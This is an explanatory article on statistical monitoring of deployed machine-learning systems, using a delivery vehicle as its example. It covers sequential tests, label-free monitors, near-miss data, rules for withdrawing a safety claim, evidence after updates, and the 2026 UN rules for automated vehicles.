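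Waiting for two failures before raising an alarm works better. The probability of two or more failures in 300,000 trips is 80% at the higher rate and 3.7% at the original rate. But if the company repeats this check every 25 days, a vehicle that still meets the limit has a 41% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

The cause of a failure can be more informative than the number of failures. Suppose the vehicle hits someone in a reflective jacket, and the detector misses the jacket every time engineers repeat the encounter on a test track. They can then estimate the failure rate from how often people wear such jackets, and a single collision might be enough to withdraw the claim.

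### Tests that allow constant checking

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a test that stays valid however often someone looks at the results. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on the model's error rate in use exceeds an upper bound on its earlier error rate plus a chosen tolerance. The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously with a stated probability, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. With an ordinary confidence bound, that chance grows as the checks are repeated.

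An older test, by Abraham Wald, shows how this is possible for a simple count of failures. After n trips with k failures, the company calculates

ratio = 10ᵏ · e^(−0.000009n),

which is how many times likelier the record is at a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ than at 10⁻⁶. Each failure multiplies the ratio by ten, and successful trips slowly reduce it. If the true rate is 10⁻⁶ or less, the ratio doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The company can therefore check after every trip and withdraw the claim when the ratio reaches 20. Two failures in the first 179,000 trips would be enough, as would three in the first 435,000. If the rate is 10⁻⁵ from the start, the alarm takes between 18 and 31 days on average.

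Smaller increases in the error rate take longer to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay of its method is inversely related to the size of the increase. If the delivery vehicle's failure rate only doubled, a version of Wald's test designed for that increase would take about two years on average to detect it.

A long good record can also delay the alarm. After 3.0 million trips without a failure, the ratio is about 2 × 10⁻¹², and it would take 14 failures in quick succession to bring it to 20. Podkopaev and Ramdas address this by repeatedly starting new tests and responding to the first alarm from any of them. If the company starts one test a month, each with a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average time to the first false alarm is at least about 20 months.

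Their experiments concern much more common errors. In one, they added fog to photographs and treated a drop in coverage of five percentage points as harmful. Only the heaviest fog consistently caused an alarm. That drop is 50,000 times a limit of 10⁻⁶, so for rare failures the company should use the claimed rate as the threshold, which the method allows. The method also needs the correct answers, though they can arrive late.

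### Monitoring with few labels or none

Somebody will probably notice a collision, but finding missed obstacles that caused no harm means labelling frames. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that reduces this work through prediction-powered inference, which combines a few true labels with many predicted by a second model. In one experiment, each step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled images, and the images gradually got noisier. The error rate passed the limit at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm around step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor that used only the true labels. A third monitor, which used no true labels, never raised an alarm. These settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a decision to withdraw a safety claim.

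Other methods use no labels. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that generates many slightly different versions of a model's predictions and measures how often they disagree with the model. The monitor raises an alarm if the largest disagreement is unusually higher on new inputs than on familiar ones. The table shows how often it detected shifts that had made models worse.

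| Data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Everyday photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Images of lymph node tissue | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The heart disease results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for 50 inputs. The test also allows a 10% chance of a false alarm at each check, so daily checks would produce about three false alarms a month.

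Label-free monitors can't detect a change in the correct responses if the distribution of inputs stays the same, because anything calculated only from the inputs also keeps the same distribution (*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, 2026). In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), such changes cut accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points, but on nine of ten datasets a label-free monitor could hardly distinguish them from no change. When the delivery vehicle gets smaller wheels, the company therefore needs either a maintenance record that reaches the safety team or new labels for low kerbs.

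Label-free signals can still be useful when the inputs change. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) combined three such signals for models that processed Telegram and Reddit data. As the models aged, their error rates rose from 0.13 and 0.15 to 0.35, and the combined signal tended to rise with them (rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.90).

A monitor that makes fewer mistakes can take longer to raise an alarm. In a comparison with an existing monitor called WATCH, the monitor in *What Changed?* (2026) had no false alarms or misses, but it needed 500 to 1,650 more samples than WATCH to detect a change. At one sample per trip, the delivery fleet would collect that many in one to three and a half hours, while a hospital model used on ten patients a day would need 50 to 165 days.

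### Near misses as early evidence

A near miss is an event that could easily have become a failure, such as the vehicle stopping within half a metre of a person. Suppose this happens once in 1,000 trips, and there is one collision for every 1,000 near misses. The fleet makes 12,000 trips a day, so it has about 12 near misses a day, and a tenfold rise would be obvious within a day.

A rise in near misses predicts more collisions only if the ratio of collisions to near misses stays about the same. A software update could change that ratio by making the vehicle brake later but harder, or by making it stop abruptly for harmless objects. The log must also include near misses from the faults that cause collisions. If the detector misses pedestrians in reflective jackets, the vehicle doesn't brake for them and may record nothing unusual until it hits one. An independent sensor or complaints from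 pedestrians might reveal the earlier near misses.

The ratio of collisions to near misses is also hard to measure, because collisions are rare. Three collisions and 3,000 near misses give a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.9 collisions per 1,000 near misses. Near misses are therefore better for detecting a change than for estimating a failure rate of 10⁻⁶.

Some learned monitors try to predict a failure while a task is under way. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) separates the share of failures that raise any alarm from the share of those alarms that come before the failure begins. An alarm after a collision counts towards the first share but comes too late to prevent the collision.

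*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested a monitor for robots that keeps learning after release. On one set of tasks, it raised an alarm on 48% of failing attempts before the time at which the fastest successful attempt finished, compared with 39% for a monitor that didn't learn. Some of those alarms may have come too late to save the attempt. The learning monitor raised false alarms on 8% to 9% of successful attempts in most tests, but on 19% to 37% when several conditions drifted together. It adjusts its alarm threshold only after successes. In one set of tests, adjusting the threshold after failures too reduced the share of failures flagged from 94% to 29%, probably because the monitor came to treat failures as normal.

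### Deciding in advance what withdraws the claim

After a failure, a company has an incentive to explain it away or to change the definition. Rules written before release make this harder. For the delivery vehicle, they might be:

| Observation | Response |
|---|---|
| The ratio in Wald's test reaches 20 | Withdraw the claim |
| One failure reveals a fault common enough to exceed the limit | Withdraw the claim |
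| Heavy rain exceeds its stated share of trips | Suspend service in heavy rain and recalculate the rate |
| Near misses double over a week | Investigate, and restrict the service if the cause is unclear |
| The wheels, sensors or traffic rules change | Stop using old results for the affected inputs |
| Trips or failures are missing from the log | Treat the claim as unsupported until someone recovers them |

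After withdrawing the claim, the company might still run its vehicles at walking pace, for example, if separate evidence supports that. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the claim is true, since 300,000 trips without a failure only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ per trip.

### What evidence survives a model update

When a system is updated, its operating record so far is for the old version. According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, the standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They think this is arguably too strict, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. It is hard to decide how much the old record should count as evidence for the new version.

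*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states a confidence c that the new system's failure rate is no higher than the old one's, along with some belief about the old rate.

Suppose the delivery company is 99% confident that the old version's failure rate was at most 10⁻⁶, and 99% confident that the new version is no worse. Before the new version makes any trips, its worst-case probability of failing on the next trip is 2%, because the two 1% doubts could add up to a 2% chance that it always fails. After 10,000 trips without a failure, which take the fleet less than a day, this worst-case probability falls to 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. Those trips alone would give a 95% upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴ on the failure rate, so the old version's record adds a lot of evidence if the two beliefs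 are justified.

As with a single system, the worst case can't fall below the stated rate, here 10⁻⁶, unless the assessor assigns some probability to perfection. In one example from Littlewood and colleagues, this limit is 10⁻³, but if the assessor is 50% confident that the old system was perfect, 10,000 successes lower the worst case to 3.7 × 10⁻⁵.

They also warn against using beliefs about the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one. This is too optimistic even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse, because the assessor still doesn't know how much better it is. It may be only slightly better than a poor old system. With one of their priors, this approach gives a failure probability of 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ after 100,000 successes, while the worst case is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵.

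The belief that the system has improved needs its own evidence. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor that can only trigger a safe action. If the monitor works as intended, the new system handles every input that the old one handled, so high confidence in the improvement is reasonable. Retraining a detector doesn't justify the same confidence, because it can change the response to any frame. The company could check whether earlier retrainings made the vehicle safer, but Zhao and colleagues note that telling such low failure rates apart may take an infeasible amount of failure-free driving.

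Other evidence survives more easily:

| Evidence from the old version | Use after retraining the detector |
|---|---|
| Shares of rain, darkness and other conditions | Still valid if customers use the service in the same way |
| Labelled frames | Can test the new detector if developers didn't use them for training or tuning |
| Outcomes of whole trips | Count only through a justified belief in improvement |
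| Proofs about the safety monitor | Still valid if the monitor and their assumptions haven't changed |

Replaying old frames can't replace whole trips, because a new detector may lead the vehicle along a different path, where the camera would record different frames.

A monitor can keep the same false-alarm guarantee through many updates. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) achieves this for systems that look up documents before answering questions. The developer must calibrate and certify each new version before deployment and count every certification attempt, including failed ones, against a fixed error budget.

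### Reporting rules for automated vehicles

Regulators are starting to require some of this monitoring. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles, which take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Manufacturers must monitor and report how their vehicles perform in use and fit them with a data storage system, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). The rules consist of a Global Technical Regulation, which Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the UK and the United States have endorsed, and a parallel regulation, No. 185, for approving vehicles.

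The rules don't set one failure rate that every vehicle must meet. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, says the approach centres on a safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, an official who helped lead the drafting said in March that the rules rely less on pass/fail tests than on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service reports. Much of the evidence on whether a vehicle is safe enough will therefore have to come from in-service reports.

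It is not yet clear whether monitoring reports on automated driving systems will contain enough exposure data, such as mileage or hours, to check a failure rate. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) mentions a framework for monitoring and reporting but no duty to report either figure. GlobalAutoRegs also records that in May the drafting group still listed the practical implementation of in-service monitoring as further work, along with system updates and thresholds. American crash reports already lack enough exposure data because most robotaxi companies don't publish their mileage.

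A regulator could check a rate if each report gave hours, miles and trips for every software version, broken down by place and conditions, with all failures counted under one definition. Even then, checking the strictest targets would take years. Showing that a system meets the European Commission's indicative rate would take 30 million hours without a death. At an average of 25 miles per hour, Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles amount to about 11 million hours, little more than a third of that.
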